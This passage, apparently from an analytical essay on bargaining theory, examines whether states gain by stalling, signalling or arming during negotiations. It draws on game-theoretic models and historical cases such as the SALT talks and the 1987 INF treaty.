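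This is weak evidence, because an officer could be tired of waiting without thinking that China gained from the delay. The Japanese government may also have held back because a war would have endangered its alliance with Britain. Its patience ran out on 7 May, when it sent China an ultimatum, which Dong's account leaves out. China accepted the reduced demands two days later. Lu's delays won better terms, but China still signed under the threat of force.

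Dong briefly describes a third episode, from 1946, when the American general George Marshall was trying to broker peace between China's Nationalist government and the Communists. According to Dong, the Communists delayed the talks to strengthen their hold on the north-east, but blamed the delays on scattered personnel, poor communications equipment and a lack of transport. These excuses were plausible because a guerrilla army could be expected to have all three problems.

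The episode fits the model poorly in other ways. Both sides were trying to grow, and Cheng's study of the Chongqing peace talks of autumn 1945 describes them racing to recover territory after the Japanese surrender. The Nationalist leader, Chiang Kai-shek, was also under American pressure to keep negotiating, so his willingness to talk is weak evidence of what he believed. Full-scale civil war broke out in the summer of 1946.

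Two worked cases and a sketch cannot establish how often stalling succeeds, and Dong calls for a larger collection. The two worked cases also differ in too many ways. Japan thought China could not grow and found its delays natural, but it expected Russia to grow and found its excuses strange. Either difference could explain why Japan fought one and not the other. A useful additional case would be a government that saw through the excuses of a rival it had not expected to grow. The model predicts at least a risk of attack in such a case, whereas a government that considered only its prior belief about the rival's growth would keep waiting.

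### Stalling by a side that is not growing

In Dong's model, a static A never stalls, because it would lose 0.01 by delaying. A loss that small would not stop many real governments from dragging out talks to look tough at home or to get a better offer. Dong acknowledges this simplification and suggests that later work let static sides bluff.

In *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?*, Leventoğlu and Tarar (2008) show how ordinary haggling can produce delay. They study a dissatisfied state whose rival does not know how costly war would be for that state. In many earlier models, the rival's first offer either succeeds or leads to war, and nobody makes a counteroffer. In one such model, by Powell, this happens because a state can go to war only in rounds when the other side makes the offer, so the dissatisfied state cannot back up its own offer with a threat of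 war.

In Leventoğlu and Tarar's model, where either side can fight in any round, a sufficiently patient state can reject a low offer, live with the status quo for one more round and then make a demand that its rival accepts.

Suppose a static A can do this. B would accept any split that left it 0.50, so A can demand 0.50 in the next round. Rejecting B's offer and waiting is then worth 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.46 to A, while fighting is worth only 0.35. A therefore has good reason to prolong the talks even though it will never get stronger.

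In these peaceful equilibria, B offers enough at once if it is more patient than A. If B is less patient, it starts with a low offer and the two sides reach a deal one round later. In Leventoğlu and Tarar's model, a low first offer can also lead to war, especially when the dissatisfied state's leader expects to lose office soon and so cares little about later payoffs.

The length of talks may also reflect how willing a state is to fight. *How Moderately Resolute States Extract Concessions in Crises*, a summary of Noam Reich's 2025 article *Dynamic Screening in International Crises*, describes a model in which the most determined states lose patience with diplomacy and fight, while the least determined soon give in. Moderately determined states negotiate the longest and are more likely to win concessions because they give the other side more time to back down.

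A rising side can stall more safely when static sides also prolong talks, because delay is then weaker evidence of growth and B should be more patient. Suppose that half of all static As deliberately prolong talks and 45 per cent of the others are delayed for innocent reasons. Then 72.5 per cent of static As negotiate slowly, and the prior above which B attacks in the two-period game rises from 0.265 to 0.367. A rising side would be safest if all static As stalled, since B would then learn nothing from delay and would attack only above 0.444.

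Another of Dong's assumptions, that B makes all the offers, has the opposite effect. It means a static A gets 0.35 whether B settles promptly or attacks, so A has no reason to clear itself of suspicion. A real government with nothing to hide would usually lose a great deal in a war and would want to offer proof, such as inspections, so its rival would have good reason to be suspicious if it offered only excuses. In the model, B can only attack or wait, and cannot ask for such proof or set a deadline.

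In Leventoğlu and Tarar's model, the states that haggle peacefully have constant strength. The model leaves out mobilisation and the search for allies, though Leventoğlu and Tarar mention that either could lead a state to attack if it did not get an agreement quickly. B therefore still has to work out whether a slow negotiator wants better terms or more time to arm.

Scholars can also disagree in hindsight about whether a negotiator was stalling. The six-party talks on North Korea's nuclear programme began in 2003 and led to an agreement in February 2007. Leventoğlu and Tarar cite them as an example of offers and counteroffers ending peacefully in a deal. Dong cites the fifth and sixth rounds as an example of deliberate delay. North Korea carried out its first nuclear test in October 2006, between sessions of the fifth round.

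## Can talks show whether a rival intends to arm?

A wants B to stay unarmed whether or not A itself plans to arm, so A has a reason to claim to be peaceful either way. If governments that plan to arm give the same answer as those that don't, B learns nothing by asking A about its plans.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) works out how much such talk can convey when one party knows a fact and the other has to act on it, but they want somewhat different actions. Suppose an admiral knows how many ships the navy needs, and any number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The treasury wants to buy exactly that many, while the admiral always wants 10 more. If the treasury believed exact figures, the admiral would inflate them. He can still credibly report whether the navy needs more or fewer than 30 ships, and the treasury then buys 65 if he says more and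 15 if he says fewer. If the navy needs exactly 30, he wants 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. He prefers 65 if it needs more and 15 if it needs fewer, so he has no reason to lie. An admiral who wanted 25 extra ships could convey nothing. In general, talk can be more precise when the parties' interests are closer.

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, found that cheap talk can sometimes prevent an arms race, even though each rival always wants the other unarmed.

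### How a few committed armers frighten everyone

In their model, A and B each decide whether to build a new weapon without seeing what the other decides. If neither builds, both get 0. A government that stays unarmed while its rival builds loses *d*. Building costs *c*, which includes political and moral costs as well as money, and each government knows only its own *c*. A government that builds alone also gains *µ*. In this example, *d* = 100, *µ* = 2, and each government's *c* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 80. Since *c* is always less than *d*, a government that expects its rival to build will build too.

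A government whose cost is below 2 builds arms no matter what it expects its rival to do. These committed armers make up 2.5 per cent of governments. All the others would stay unarmed if they were sure their rival would too.

They cannot be sure, however. With a 2.5 per cent chance of meeting a committed armer, a government loses 2.5 on average by staying unarmed. If it builds, it pays *c* but has a 97.5 per cent chance of gaining 2. The 5.6 per cent of governments with costs below 4.45 will therefore build. Their rivals can work this out, and a 5.6 per cent chance of facing an armed opponent makes it worth building at any cost up to 7.45. That raises the share that build to 9.3 per cent, and repeating the reasoning raises it to 14, 20, 26, 35, 45, 58, 73, 92 and finally 100 per cent. Every government ends up worse off than if neither side had built.

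Baliga and Sjöström call the exact condition for this the multiplier condition:

*F*(*c*) × *d* ≥ *c* for every possible cost *c*,

where *F*(*c*) is the share of governments whose cost is *c* or less. The left side is what a government expects to lose by staying unarmed if everyone with a lower cost builds. Here it equals 1.25*c*, so the condition holds. Universal arming is then the only equilibrium, however small *µ* is, as long as it is above zero.

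The condition fails if few governments have low costs of arming. Suppose that 10 per cent have costs spread evenly below 40 and the rest have costs between 40 and 80. A government with a cost of 40 then expects to lose only 10 by staying unarmed, so it need not arm out of fear. In one equilibrium, fewer than 1 per cent of governments build, although universal arming is also possible. Whether fear spreads therefore depends less on how many governments are committed to arming than on how many are only slightly less willing to arm.

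### Why the toughest and the mildest give the same answer

Baliga and Sjöström prove that talks cannot work by having tough governments admit that they are tough and mild ones say that they are peaceful. A rival that hears a hostile message will tend to arm, so a tough government would rather claim to be peaceful. If messages did separate tough governments from mild ones, an arms race would follow whatever anyone said.

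They introduce a less obvious arrangement with an example of three types. A very tough government always arms. A normal one arms only if it is almost sure that its rival will. A fairly tough one, in between, wants to do whatever its rival does. They give no figures, so keep *d* = 100 and *µ* = 2, and suppose that 5 per cent of governments are very tough with a cost of 1, 30 per cent are fairly tough with a cost of 6, and 65 per cent are normal with a cost of 30. (These normal governments arm once they see a 29 per cent chance that their rival will. They are more nervous than in the original sketch, which lets the fear reach them.)

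Without talks, every government arms. A fairly tough government that expects only very tough ones to arm loses 5 on average if it stays unarmed and 4.1 if it builds, so it builds. A normal government then has a 35 per cent chance of facing an armed rival. It loses 35 on average if it stays unarmed and 28.7 if it builds, so it builds too.

Both governments now send a message at the same time, either peaceful or hostile, before deciding whether to arm. In equilibrium, normal and very tough governments send the peaceful message, and fairly tough ones send the hostile message. What they do next depends on both messages.

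| Messages | Who sent them | Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hostile | Two fairly tough governments | Neither builds | 9% |
| One of each | One fairly tough, one of another type | Both build | 42% |
| Both peaceful | Two normal governments | Neither builds | 42% |
| Both peaceful | One very tough, one normal | Only the very tough one builds | 6.5% |
| Both peaceful | Two very tough governments | Both build | Under 1% |

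Neither side builds in 51 per cent of pairs, compared with none before. No type of government gains by switching messages. A very tough government sends the peaceful message because its rival is then unarmed 65 per cent of the time instead of 30. A normal government loses 14 on average after a peaceful message and would lose 21 after a hostile one.

The fairly tough government behaves most strangely, since its hostile message often brings on an arms race. But it loses little by arming and would lose a great deal if caught unarmed, so it mostly wants to know what its rival will do, and after a hostile message it always knows. Sending that message leaves it with an average loss of 4.2. If it sent the peaceful message instead, it would lose 6.8 by trusting a peaceful reply, or 4.7 by then arming.

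B cannot tell from a peaceful message whether A is sincere. Before the talks, B thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that A is very tough, meaning committed to arming. After a peaceful message, B's estimate rises to 7 per cent, because B can now rule out that A is fairly tough. B could rule out that A is very tough only after a hostile message. Talks still help, because two governments that exchange peaceful messages no longer have to fear that the other is fairly tough and would arm out of fear. A normal government still runs a 7 per cent risk of being caught unarmed, which it accepts because arming would cost it 30.

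A committed armer will never alert its rival, so Baliga and Sjöström show that no form of cheap talk can prevent an otherwise certain arms race unless committed armers sometimes get to build unopposed.

They match the three strategies to historical cases. Hitler, who signed the Anglo-German Naval Agreement of 1935 without meaning to keep it, followed what they call an "insincere dovish strategy". Winston Churchill's 1913 proposal that Britain and Germany stop building battleships for a year was a sincere peaceful message. Germany gave a hostile answer and both sides kept building, as the model predicts, although the two countries had already been racing for years. Ronald Reagan, who called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later reached arms agreements with it, fits the hostile strategy less well. In the model, a hostile message leads to restraint only when the other side answers with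 another hostile message, and Mikhail Gorbachev did not send one.

### When peaceful messages stop working

Talks work well only if committed armers are rare. If more than 12 per cent of governments in the three-type example were very tough, with 30 per cent still fairly tough, a normal government would do better sending the hostile message, and the arrangement would break down. Baliga and Sjöström prove that talks can make an arms race almost disappear as *µ* approaches zero, but the chance of an arms race falls slowly. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 80 and 2.5 per cent of governments are committed armers, neither side builds in 53 per cent of pairs. Raising this to 85 per cent would require *µ* to fall to 0.1, which means one committed armer in 800 governments.

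The result also fails when the gain from acting alone is large. If *µ* rises from 2 to 3 in the three-type example, a fairly tough government does better by claiming to be peaceful and then arming. If the gain is large enough, both sides will arm whatever they have heard. Baliga and Sjöström therefore say that their result does not apply to decisions about starting a war when striking first brings a large advantage. The same problem would arise with a weapon that gave its first owner a lasting lead.

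Even where these conditions hold, the two sides may ignore each other's messages, because ignoring them is also always an equilibrium. The theory shows that talks can calm an arms race, but not how often they do.

Outsiders can make matters worse. Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, add an extremist on A's side who wants A to arm and knows how close it is to doing so. He makes a hostile public statement when it will be enough to make A arm. B realises this and arms, so A arms too, even though both know what the extremist wants. His silence also worries B, because he has no need to speak if A is going to arm anyway.

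### Why a threat can be more believable than a promise

B learns little from A's claim to be peaceful, because A risks nothing if B believes it. If B believes that A is hostile, however, B may arm, find allies or strike first. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, argues that these dangers make threats informative, even when they are only words that a diplomat delivers in private.

In autumn 1876, Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied, privately and delicately, that it could not guarantee its neutrality. Germany had not staked its reputation before any audience, but from then on Russia expected it to support Austria. Trager argues that the reply could have driven Russia into an alliance with France, Germany's main enemy, and that Germany would not have taken this risk for an ally it did not mean to protect. Germany's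 interest in Austria's survival was already known, so the reply may only have strengthened what Russia already believed.

In Trager's main numerical example, A wants to stop B from taking some step, and B thinks there is a 14 per cent chance that A would fight over it. If A makes a threat, B gives way 66 per cent of the time, and prepares for war and attacks the other 34 per cent. If war would be very damaging for A, it would rather concede the issue than risk an attack, so it keeps quiet. A threat therefore raises B's estimate that A would fight to 31 per cent, even though more than two thirds of threats are still bluffs. If A makes no threat, B's estimate falls to zero.

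Silence is less reassuring when B is more likely to resist. The most determined A then hides its intentions and attacks by surprise, because a warning would only give B time to prepare. In one numerical example, a threat raises B's estimate from 14 to 49 per cent, while silence lowers it only to 13. Trager's example is Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor. If Israel had threatened to bomb it, Iraq would probably have readied its air defences instead of stopping construction.

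The same reasoning applies to a government that builds while it negotiates. If it threatens to build more unless the terms improve, its rival may respond by building more too, and that risk gives the rival some reason to believe the threat. Trager's argument gives the rival no reason to believe a promise not to build, because making one doesn't carry that risk.

### Signals that cost something

A government can make a message more believable by accepting a loss, or the risk of one, to send it. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways to do this. Leaders tie their hands when they make a commitment that would lose them support at home if they broke it. They sink costs when they spend money at the start, for instance by mobilising troops, that they cannot recover whatever happens.

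The idea of tying hands goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling. Reiter (2025) recounts in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* that the United States in the 1950s needed a way to make its threats to fight for distant interests believable. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and he finds it puzzling that real leaders sometimes do.

These signals are meant to show that a government will fight, but showing that it will not arm is harder. Suppose B's trust is worth 20 to a peaceful A, because both sides can then save the cost of arming, and 30 to an aggressive A, which can then arm unopposed. If A burned money worth 25 to prove its good faith, only an aggressive A would find this worthwhile. So a signal of peaceful intentions has to harm an aggressive government more than it harms a peaceful one.

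Andrew Kydd argued in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) that talks can reveal a rival's intentions only if trustworthy governments are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. A trustworthy government may then be able to make a concession that an aggressive one would not risk.

Suppose A can scrap some of its missiles before the main negotiations begin. Each missile it scraps leaves it a little more exposed in case B turns out to be aggressive, which costs either kind of A 1. An aggressive A loses another 2 because it had plans for the missile. Scrapping *g* missiles therefore costs a peaceful A *g* and an aggressive A 3*g*. If this earns B's trust, a peaceful A will scrap up to 20 missiles and an aggressive A will scrap up to 10. Any number between 10 and 20 tells them apart. The general condition is

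*V*ₐ/*k*ₐ ≤ *g* ≤ *V*ₚ/*k*ₚ,

where *V* is the value of B's trust, *k* is the cost of scrapping one missile, and the subscripts stand for an aggressive and a peaceful A.

Suppose A offered to scrap obsolete missiles that neither an aggressive nor a peaceful A planned to use. Each missile would be the same loss to both. An aggressive A would then scrap up to 30 and a peaceful A only 20, so no number of scrapped missiles would show that A was peaceful. The concession has to reduce a capability that an aggressive government would want to use.

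Fear of B can also rule out a revealing concession. If exposure lowers A's payoff by 5 per missile instead of 1, a peaceful A will scrap at most 4, but an aggressive A will scrap slightly more than 4. Scholars disagree about how common this is. According to Yoder and Haynes (2020), offensive realists think states have to assume the worst about each other, while others think peaceful states can always find a signal that requires enough sacrifice to be believed but is safe enough to send. In this example, such a signal exists as long as exposure lowers A's payoff by no more than 4 per missile. Yoder and Haynes noted that there was little empirical work on when states can build trust this way.

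### Can an insincere rival afford a small concession?

An aggressive A loses 18 by scrapping 6 missiles but gains 30 if B trusts it, so B should expect some aggressive governments to imitate peaceful ones and should respond with caution. Suppose B thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that A is aggressive and will stay unarmed only if that estimate falls to 10 per cent. In equilibrium, every peaceful A scraps the missiles and so do 44 per cent of aggressive ones. After A scraps them, B's estimate falls to exactly 10 per cent, and B trusts A six times out of ten. If A scrapped only 3 missiles, aggressive governments would imitate just as often, but B would trust A only three times out of ten.

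*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) finds similar imitation in a model of conflict across generations. When reassurance requires a moderate sacrifice, hostile senders copy it just often enough to keep the other side undecided. If the sacrifice is large enough, they stop copying it. *Inefficient Concessions and Mediation* compares concessions with gifts and describes a model by the economist Colin Camerer in which good partners give a gift of a certain minimum value and bad partners give nothing.

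In the missile example, the minimum is 10 missiles, but it rises with what an aggressive A would gain by arming. If arming unopposed were worth 90 to it, an aggressive A would scrap up to 30 missiles to win B's trust. A peaceful A would still scrap no more than 20, so B could not use any concession to tell the two apart. A rival can therefore prove less through concessions when a secret build-up could change the balance of power more.

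A can gain from stalling even if B doesn't trust it, as long as B keeps talking. If a year of talks is worth 15 to A, as in the first example of rearmament, and a goodwill gesture that lowers A's payoff by 5 secures that year, A still gains 10.

Kydd applied his theory to Gorbachev's efforts to reassure the West. In August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing and invited the United States to do the same. American officials dismissed this as propaganda, partly because the Soviets had just finished a series of tests and so were giving up little. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced he would cut the armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw tank divisions from Eastern Europe. This was much harder to dismiss, because a government that planned to attack Western Europe would have needed those divisions. But by then Gorbachev had also released dissidents and loosened censorship. These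 reforms increased Western trust without exposing the Soviet Union to attack, so it is hard to tell how much of the trust came from the military concessions.

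## Does building up improve the terms a side can get?

A side can get better terms by building up, even if it deceives no one. If B watches A grow stronger and would rather not fight, B may have to offer A more. How much more depends on what each side loses while the talks go on and what it would get if they failed.

### What waiting and failure are worth

In the earlier examples, one side usually made a last offer that left the other only what it could have got by fighting. Real negotiators can usually answer an offer with one of their own. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, analysed two parties who take turns proposing how to divide something worth 1. Either can refuse and make its own proposal in the next round, but delay costs them both. A share that arrives a round later is worth only *δ*₁ times as much to A, and *δ*₂ times as much to B. If A proposes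 first, it gets

(1 − *δ*₂) / (1 − *δ*₁*δ*₂)

and B accepts at once.

To see why, suppose A asks for *x* whenever it proposes, and B asks for *y* whenever it proposes. B can get *y* by waiting a round, which is worth *δ*₂*y* now, so A has to leave B exactly that much: 1 − *x* = *δ*₂*y*. By the same reasoning, 1 − *y* = *δ*₁*x*. Solving the two equations for *x* gives the formula.

If both discount factors are 0.90, A gets 0.53, slightly more than half because it proposes first. If A's factor rises to 0.95, A gets 0.69. If B's rises to 0.95 instead, A gets 0.34. A patient party loses little by refusing an offer, so its opponent has to offer it more. Rubinstein also considers parties who pay a fixed sum for each round, as a government does when it keeps an army mobilised. If the first proposer pays less per round than its opponent, it gets everything.

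In Tingley's experiment, by contrast, caring about the future made fighting more likely, because the players' strength changed between rounds. In Rubinstein's model, only the date changes during the talks. Lutz-Alexander Busch and Quan Wen dropped that assumption in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (1995). Their parties play another game after each round that ends without agreement, much as two states might each decide whether to build that year. If the parties are patient enough, many settlements become possible, and they may delay even when both are rational and fully informed. Rubinstein's exact formula is therefore unreliable for rivals who can arm between meetings, but the link between how much a side loses by waiting and the terms it gets holds in many other models.

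If two parties are equally patient and can exchange offers quickly, they end up close to an even split. With discount factors of 0.99, the first proposer gets 0.503 of the total. Rasmusen also derives an even split, but from the argument that whoever has the bigger share loses more if the talks break down and so has less reason to be tough.

What A and B have to split is the surplus that a war would destroy. If their war payoffs are *a* and *b*, an even split of the surplus gives A

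*a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)/2 = (1 + *a* − *b*)/2.

This gives A 0.425, as before, at the original war payoffs of 0.35 and 0.50, and 0.875 if A's build-up moves them to 0.80 and 0.05. The build-up is worth 0.45 to A, so A gains from it if it costs less than that and B neither attacks nor builds in reply. B may well attack, because with the weights of 0.2 and 0.8 used earlier, it would rather start a preventive war than let A's war payoff rise above 0.475. A could therefore add at most 0.125 to its share by building openly.

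Only the difference between the two war payoffs affects the terms. A weapon that makes war worse for both sides by the same amount widens the bargaining range but leaves A's share unchanged. If both war payoffs fell by 0.20, A would still get 0.425.

The even split also assumes that talks can collapse into war without either side choosing it. Suppose instead that war comes only if one side walks out. A's threat to walk out then matters only if A expects more from war than from further bargaining. Two equally patient sides would get about 0.50 of the prize each, so A would gain nothing from a build-up that raised its war payoff from 0.35 to 0.45. If the build-up raised that payoff to 0.80, A would still gain 0.30, because B would have to offer it 0.80 to keep it from walking out. A modest build-up may therefore be wasted even if B doesn't respond to it.

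### When both sides build

Suppose each side can buy a programme for 0.04 that raises its own war payoff by 0.10 and lowers its rival's by the same amount. If they split the surplus evenly, their payoffs after paying for any programme are as follows:

| | B does not build | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not build** | A 0.425, B 0.575 | A 0.325, B 0.635 |
| **A builds** | A 0.485, B 0.475 | A 0.385, B 0.535 |

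Each side does better by building, whatever the other does. When both build, they divide the province just as they would if neither had built, and each is 0.04 worse off.

Building gives A a lasting advantage if matching it would cost B more than B would gain. That would be the case if B's programme cost 0.12 instead of 0.04, and A would then keep its 0.485. A build-up therefore gives the most leverage against a rival for whom keeping up is expensive or slow. If it is only slow, A has to reach a deal before the rival catches up.

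### How talks can encourage arming

Governments may also arm because they expect talks later. In *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization*, Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2017) study two rivals who each decide in secret whether to arm before they try to divide a prize worth 1. Suppose, consistent with their assumptions, that arming costs 0.06, war destroys a fifth of the prize, and an armed side beats an unarmed one three times out of four. War is then worth 0.60 to an armed side and 0.20 to an unarmed opponent, or 0.40 to each side if both or neither have armed.

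Without talks, the rivals make demands simultaneously and fight if the demands add up to more than 1. Armed sides demand 0.60 and unarmed ones 0.40, so war breaks out only when both have armed. In equilibrium, each side arms with 40 per cent probability. At that rate, the gain from arming against an unarmed rival just offsets the cost of arming and the risk of meeting an armed one. Both sides arm, and therefore fight, in 16 per cent of disputes.

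If the two sides can talk after arming but before making their demands, some armed pairs will recognise each other and settle for half each. They cannot all do so, because an unarmed side would then have too little to lose by claiming to be armed. If one armed pair in ten settles, the chance of war falls to 14.4 per cent, as long as neither side arms more than before.

But arming has become safer, so the sides arm more often. The probability that a side arms rises to 44.4 per cent, at which point an armed side again faces a 40 per cent chance of war. It rises that far because a lower risk of war would not deter arming. The overall chance of war is the probability that a side is armed multiplied by the chance that an armed side fights. This is 0.444 × 0.40, or 17.8 per cent, which is higher than it would have been without talks.

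A mediator can avoid this because the two sides report to the mediator in private. In the same example, when only one side is armed, the best mediator usually proposes 0.60 for the armed side and 0.40 for the unarmed one, but proposes an even split one time in ten. When both sides are armed, the mediator proposes an even split 17.5 per cent of the time and otherwise walks out, and they fight. An armed side that is offered half therefore cannot tell whether its rival is armed. Its rival is equally likely to be armed or unarmed, so fighting would be worth 0.50 on average, and the side may as well accept.

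With a mediator, armed sides get no more than they could have won by fighting, while unarmed sides do better than in direct talks. The probability of arming falls to 36 per cent and the chance of war to 11 per cent. The mediator needs no spies, money or troops, and need not aim to discourage arming. Meirowitz and colleagues prove that a mediator with that aim could do no better with the same means.

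The result depends on several assumptions. Arming has to be hidden, because a visible build-up might deter the other side, and Meirowitz and colleagues leave open whether inspections would lead to more arming or less. The cost of arming has to fall in a middle range, which in this example runs only from 0.05 to 0.067. The mediator must be able to walk out and mean it, and the rivals must seldom be able to patch up a deal afterwards. (Meirowitz and colleagues asked one experienced mediator about this, who agreed that a credible threat to quit was very important.)

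The effect of talks also depends on whether they come before or after arming. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the rivals talk before they decide whether to arm, and talking can stop them from arming. Here they arm first and count on the talks to make arming less dangerous. The two results are compatible, but neither describes rivals who keep arming openly while they negotiate.

### Two build-ups in the strategic arms talks

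A programme can serve as a bargaining chip only if stopping it is worth more to B than finishing it is worth to A. The 0.04 programme in the table would leave B 0.10 worse off and A 0.06 better off, so the two could agree on any payment between 0.06 and 0.10 for cancelling it. Such a deal should be easiest early, because the payment A needs rises as it spends. Once A has spent 0.03, finishing costs only another 0.01, and A will want at least 0.09. When the programme is complete, the only gain left from a trade is the saved upkeep.

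The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union opened in Helsinki in November 1969. The Americans had two large programmes under way. One was Safeguard, a planned network of interceptor missiles to shoot down incoming warheads. The other was the MIRV, a missile that carried several warheads and could send each to a different target. The agreements of May 1972 sharply limited missile defence but did not restrict MIRVs.

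President Richard Nixon announced Safeguard, a missile defence programme with twelve planned sites, in March 1969. According to *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001), Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, knew that American missile defence worried Moscow and hoped to trade it for limits on Soviet offensive missiles. That August the Senate split evenly over the programme, and only Vice President Spiro Agnew's casting vote saved it.

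In April 1970 the Americans offered to limit each side's missile defences to its capital. Burr suspects that the White House expected a refusal, which would have helped it ask Congress for more sites. But the Soviet delegation was interested, and officials in Washington began to worry that news of this would leak and weaken support in Congress for Safeguard, the American missile defence system. In December, as *Nixon and Arms Control* recounts, Moscow formally proposed to settle missile defence first and leave offensive weapons for later, which would have let it keep modernising its missiles.

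The Americans held out for limits on both defensive and offensive missiles. The treaty they signed in Moscow allowed each country two defensive sites, cut to one in 1974, and a separate five-year agreement froze the number of missile launchers. Moscow had wanted only the treaty, so the freeze is the best evidence that Safeguard gave the Americans leverage.

Each side may have given up little, though. American intelligence analysts had noticed by August 1970 that the Soviets were scaling back the defences around Moscow, probably because a determined attack could overwhelm them. Hayes (1974), in *EQUALITY + BARGAINING CHIPS = ARMS RACE*, thought the Soviets had by then become more interested in testing new missiles than in deploying more of the old ones. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), apparently prepared in Kissinger's office for the Moscow summit, concedes that Congress would never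 have approved the full American system. Even a four-site version had tended to win support only as a bargaining chip.

The opposite happened with MIRVs. The United States first tested them in August 1968, when the Soviet Union had nothing comparable. A ban on testing was practical then because satellites and radar could detect test flights. A ban would become much harder to verify once the weapon worked, since nobody could count the warheads inside a deployed missile without opening it. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, wanted to propose that both sides stop where they were, with no MIRVs and no missile defences, but Nixon would not let him.

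In April 1970 the Americans offered to ban the testing and deployment of MIRVs, but their offer required on-site inspections and did not ban production. The Soviets proposed instead to ban production and deployment, with testing allowed and no inspections. Each offer suited the side that made it, because the Americans had already tested their MIRVs and could have kept stockpiling them, while the Soviets could have caught up on testing.

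*Special SALT Briefing Notes* blames Moscow for the failure. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, argues from White House records that Nixon and Kissinger added the inspections so that Moscow would refuse and Congress would be satisfied. Kieninger's account of American motives is more convincing, because Nixon had told Kissinger in October 1969 that MIRVs were the one issue "we really want to hold the line on".

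This does not show that Moscow would have accepted a better offer. A former member of the American delegation told WGBH, the Boston broadcaster, that senior Soviet officials believed their government would have agreed to a test ban even though the Americans were ahead. Kissinger doubted this, but he never let the delegation find out whether the Soviets would agree.

The United States was willing to bargain away Safeguard but not MIRVs, and public opposition cannot explain the difference. The Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution calling on both countries to suspend the deployment of offensive and defensive weapons. But Congress threatened to cut off funding only for Safeguard, which was mostly unbuilt. MIRVs were almost ready, they gave the United States a lead, and the Pentagon wanted them. The military had justified them largely as a way to get through Soviet missile defences. The 1972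 treaty removed most of that justification, but deployment went ahead anyway.

For a while, MIRVs improved the American position. The 1972 agreement allowed the Soviets about 1,600 land-based missiles and the Americans 1,054. The official history of the U.S. Department of Defense attributes the gap to the American lead in technology and in warheads, neither of which the agreement limited. In June 1972 Kissinger's deputy put the totals at about 5,900 American warheads and 3,700 Soviet.

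The Soviets began deploying their own MIRVs in 1974 and, by Kieninger's account, added about 500 warheads a year to their land-based force. Smith's agency had warned in 1969 that 400 large Soviet missiles might carry 3,200 warheads, enough to threaten America's missiles in their silos. The result is close to the bottom right-hand corner of the table, where both sides have paid for a programme and neither has gained from it.

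### NATO's missiles and the 1987 treaty

NATO adopted its dual-track decision in December 1979 in response to the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. The Soviet Union had begun deploying it in the mid-1970s. NATO planned to station 572 American missiles in five countries from late 1983: 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles. It promised to review how many it needed in light of any results from the talks.

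Formal negotiations began in Geneva in November 1981. President Ronald Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which NATO would deploy nothing if the Soviets scrapped their SS-20s and two older types of missile. The Soviets refused to trade weapons they already had for ones NATO had not yet deployed. In July 1982 the two chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, privately outlined a compromise that would have left each side 75 launchers in Europe and kept the Pershings out, but neither government accepted it.

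On 22 November 1983 the West German parliament approved the deployment of new American missiles, and the next day the Soviet delegation walked out of the arms talks. Moscow then moved more missiles into East Germany and Czechoslovakia. The Americans and Soviets did not resume talks until March 1985, in the week that Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. In December 1987 he and Reagan signed a treaty that banned all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviets destroyed 1,846 missiles and the Americans 846, and each side sent inspectors to the other's bases.

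Those who credit NATO's build-up point out that Moscow accepted in 1987 roughly what it had rejected in 1981. In between, the Americans had acquired a missile they could offer to give up, the Pershing II. It could hit targets in the western Soviet Union within minutes of launch, which gave Soviet leaders a strong reason to want it gone. On this view, the Soviet build-up had also backfired, because the SS-20 deployment had prompted NATO to station a more dangerous weapon closer to the Soviet border.

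The timing fits this explanation only in part. For more than a year after the first missiles arrived, the Soviets made no concessions. They walked out of the talks and deployed more missiles of their own. Then the Soviet leadership changed in 1985. Gorbachev wanted to reduce the burden of military spending and improve relations with the West, and he was willing to accept unequal cuts. He at first insisted that any treaty also restrict Reagan's planned space-based missile defence, but he dropped that condition in February 1987 although the Americans had not given way. Since he asked for nothing in return for his troop cuts of 1988, he might have withdrawn many of the SS-20s even if NATO had never deployed its missiles.

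A third explanation is that the Western peace movement deserves some of the credit. Huge demonstrations made it difficult for European governments to accept the missiles without a serious offer of talks, and the zero option was partly a response to the protests. Critics at the time suspected that some American officials liked the zero option because they expected Moscow to reject it. If so, the offer resembled the MIRV proposal of 1970, except that Moscow eventually accepted this one and the Americans had to honour it.

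Gorbachev's change of policy probably explains why there was a treaty, since NATO's missiles had been in place for over a year without producing one. The missiles do more to explain its terms. Without them, the Americans would have had much less to destroy in exchange, and Gorbachev would have found the treaty harder to defend to his generals. How much the missiles contributed is a matter of judgement, because there is no way to test what Gorbachev would have agreed to without them.

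### Why some chips are never traded

A government that wants to trade a weapon away has to persuade its rival that it will build the weapon if there is no deal. Hayes argued that this effort makes the weapon hard to give up. The government has to spend money, run tests and explain in public why the country needs the weapon, all without looking half-hearted. Officers and contractors stake their careers on the programme, and some of the scholars and officials who hear the arguments come to believe them. Similarly, a government that defends an ageing bomber for the sake of the talks has to come up with new uses for it, and then finds it cannot do without it.

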